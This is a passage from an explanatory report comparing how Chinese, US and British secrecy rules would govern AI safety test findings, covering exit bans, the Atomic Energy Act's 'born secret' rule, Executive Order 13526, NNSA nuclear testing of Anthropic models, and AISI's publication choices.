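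Separate rules on exit bans took effect on 15 September. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that the rules let the authorities stop anyone they consider a danger to the country's industrial or technological security from leaving. A ban on this ground also does not require a state secret to be involved.

Under secrecy law, people in classified posts need approval to travel. But under the reported system, Bloomberg's sources say, officials add people to the list by judging how important each one is to the country, not simply by job or employer. Many of those people probably hold no classified post. The concern about leaks is similar, though. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* cites data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff as the reported reasons Beijing advised AI executives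 in 2025 not to visit the United States.

The evidence for these limits is fairly good, but it comes largely from one news agency and its anonymous sources. China's industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment. If the reports are right, an engineer who discovered a dangerous AI capability might need permission to explain it at a workshop in London. The engineer could lawfully describe it to a foreign colleague by email, provided it was not secret and no other rule forbade it, but might hesitate to do so if they depended on officials for permission to travel.

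### How does US law compare?

The United States has two main systems of secrecy that could apply to AI findings, and one of them is stricter than China's.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, or the production of material for them, secret. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, without an official having to designate it, unless the government has declassified it. The law makes no general exception for private citizens who work it out by themselves. In 1979, the government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had put together largely from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other people published similar information, so no higher court decided whether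 the law can block the publication of such an article.

Under the US rule, an AI model that worked out a correct, unpublished detail of a nuclear bomb's design might produce secret information without an official classifying it. Chinese law requires information to be designated secret first. Because the US rule covers only nuclear matters, a model's advice on growing a virus is not automatically secret in either country.

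For most other subjects, US officials classify information under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. The subjects they may classify include scientific and technological matters relating to national security and the development of weapons of mass destruction. A government test of whether AI helps people build weapons fits easily within these subjects. The order differs from the Chinese rules mainly in what it requires of officials who want to classify information.

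| Question | China | United States (Executive Order 13526) |
|---|---|---|
| How likely must harm be? | A leak "may" cause it | Officials must reasonably expect it and be able to describe it |
| Is harm to reputation enough? | Damage to the country's reputation is a listed harm | Officials may not classify information to prevent embarrassment |
| Can a private company's own test become secret? | Unclear | Only if the government owns or controls the information, or the company produced it for the government |
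| What happens in doubtful cases? | The unit protects the matter and refers it to a secrecy authority | Officials should not classify if there is significant doubt about the need |
| Is basic research protected? | Not since 2015 | Yes, unless it clearly relates to national security |
| Can individuals object? | The rules give this right to organs and units | Anyone with authorised access can challenge a classification |
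| Are the detailed lists public? | Often not | Agencies write classification guides, and many are not public |

The order bars the classification of basic research information only if it is "not clearly related to the national security." This would protect a study of how language models store facts, but not a study of whether a model can plan a biological attack, which clearly relates to national security. So China's removal of a roughly similar exclusion in 2015 probably matters little for the findings most likely to interest a foreign government.

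The difference for private companies matters more. If an American developer tests its own model without a government contract, the order gives officials no general power to classify the result. They can still use other laws, such as the Invention Secrecy Act, which allows them to keep a private patent application secret. But an American company that only wants to publish a test score faces less legal uncertainty than a Chinese company does.

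When someone sues for a document under the Freedom of Information Act, an American judge may also consider whether officials classified it properly, although judges usually defer to the government. Chinese judges appear to check only whether officials followed the procedure.

### What does the US government withhold?

The US government keeps some AI test results secret. According to Anthropic's May 2025 account of its safety tests for Claude Opus 4, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of US nuclear weapons, tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risk. Anthropic does not publish the results. The agency gives even the company only general measures and guidance, to protect sensitive nuclear information.

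A Chinese ministry could create this arrangement under the secrecy rules, with a developer that may not see the full findings about its own model. In both countries, engineers who do not know which answers worried the testers may struggle to fix the problem. In 2025, Anthropic and the agency reported one way to reduce this difficulty. The agency supplied general indicators of dangerous conversations, and the company used them to build a filter without receiving the secret information they were based on.

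Governments can also classify tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. A US presidential memorandum of October 2024 told the National Security Agency, which collects electronic intelligence, to develop classified tests of whether AI models could worsen cyber attacks. The agency could want secrecy for defence or espionage, the same two reasons a Chinese official might have.

Other results are public, such as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2. But CAISI's assessments of Chinese models also serve American commercial interests, so they are weak evidence of how freely the US government would publish a dangerous finding about a leading American model. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which is better evidence.

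### How does Britain decide what to publish?

Britain classifies information under a government policy with three levels (official, secret and top secret), and no general statute lists the subjects officials may classify. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes certain leaks by officials and government contractors a crime, but for most of those leaks prosecutors must show that the disclosure was damaging. A finding about dangerous AI capabilities could be classified under the policy if it came from government work.

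AISI controls most of its information by choosing what to publish. In 2024, it announced that it would publish a selection of results but keep the details of its methods confidential, so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests. Its first results, published in May of that year, covered five models. AISI reported that several of them answered more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctoral training, but it identified the models only by colours.

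Leaving out the names protected the developers and made it harder for an attacker to choose a model. It also made the results less useful to a hospital or foreign government deciding which model to trust. AISI has since become more open about some risks, and its April 2026 report on network attacks gave the model's name, the number of attempts and the success rate.

Like the Shanghai laboratory, AISI publishes conclusions and general methods, and neither has an obvious reason to publish a working prompt for a weapon. An outsider cannot tell from the publications alone whether something was left out because of secrecy law, a contract with the developer or ordinary caution. The reason affects who can approve sharing it. If AISI has withheld a result without classifying it, its managers can decide to send it to a foreign institute, subject to its agreements with the developer and other laws,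 whereas a Chinese laboratory that has designated the same result as secret needs approval from a government department.

For nuclear findings, the United States may be the less flexible partner. The Atomic Energy Act lets the government share secret nuclear weapons data with another country only under a special agreement, and the US civil nuclear agreement with China does not allow it. A Chinese department could approve sending a comparable finding abroad if it were classified at one of the two lower levels of secrecy. If an American test showed that a Chinese model had produced accurate secret information about bomb design, US officials could probably use the new channel to say that the model was dangerous, but not to show the Chinese developer what it had produced.
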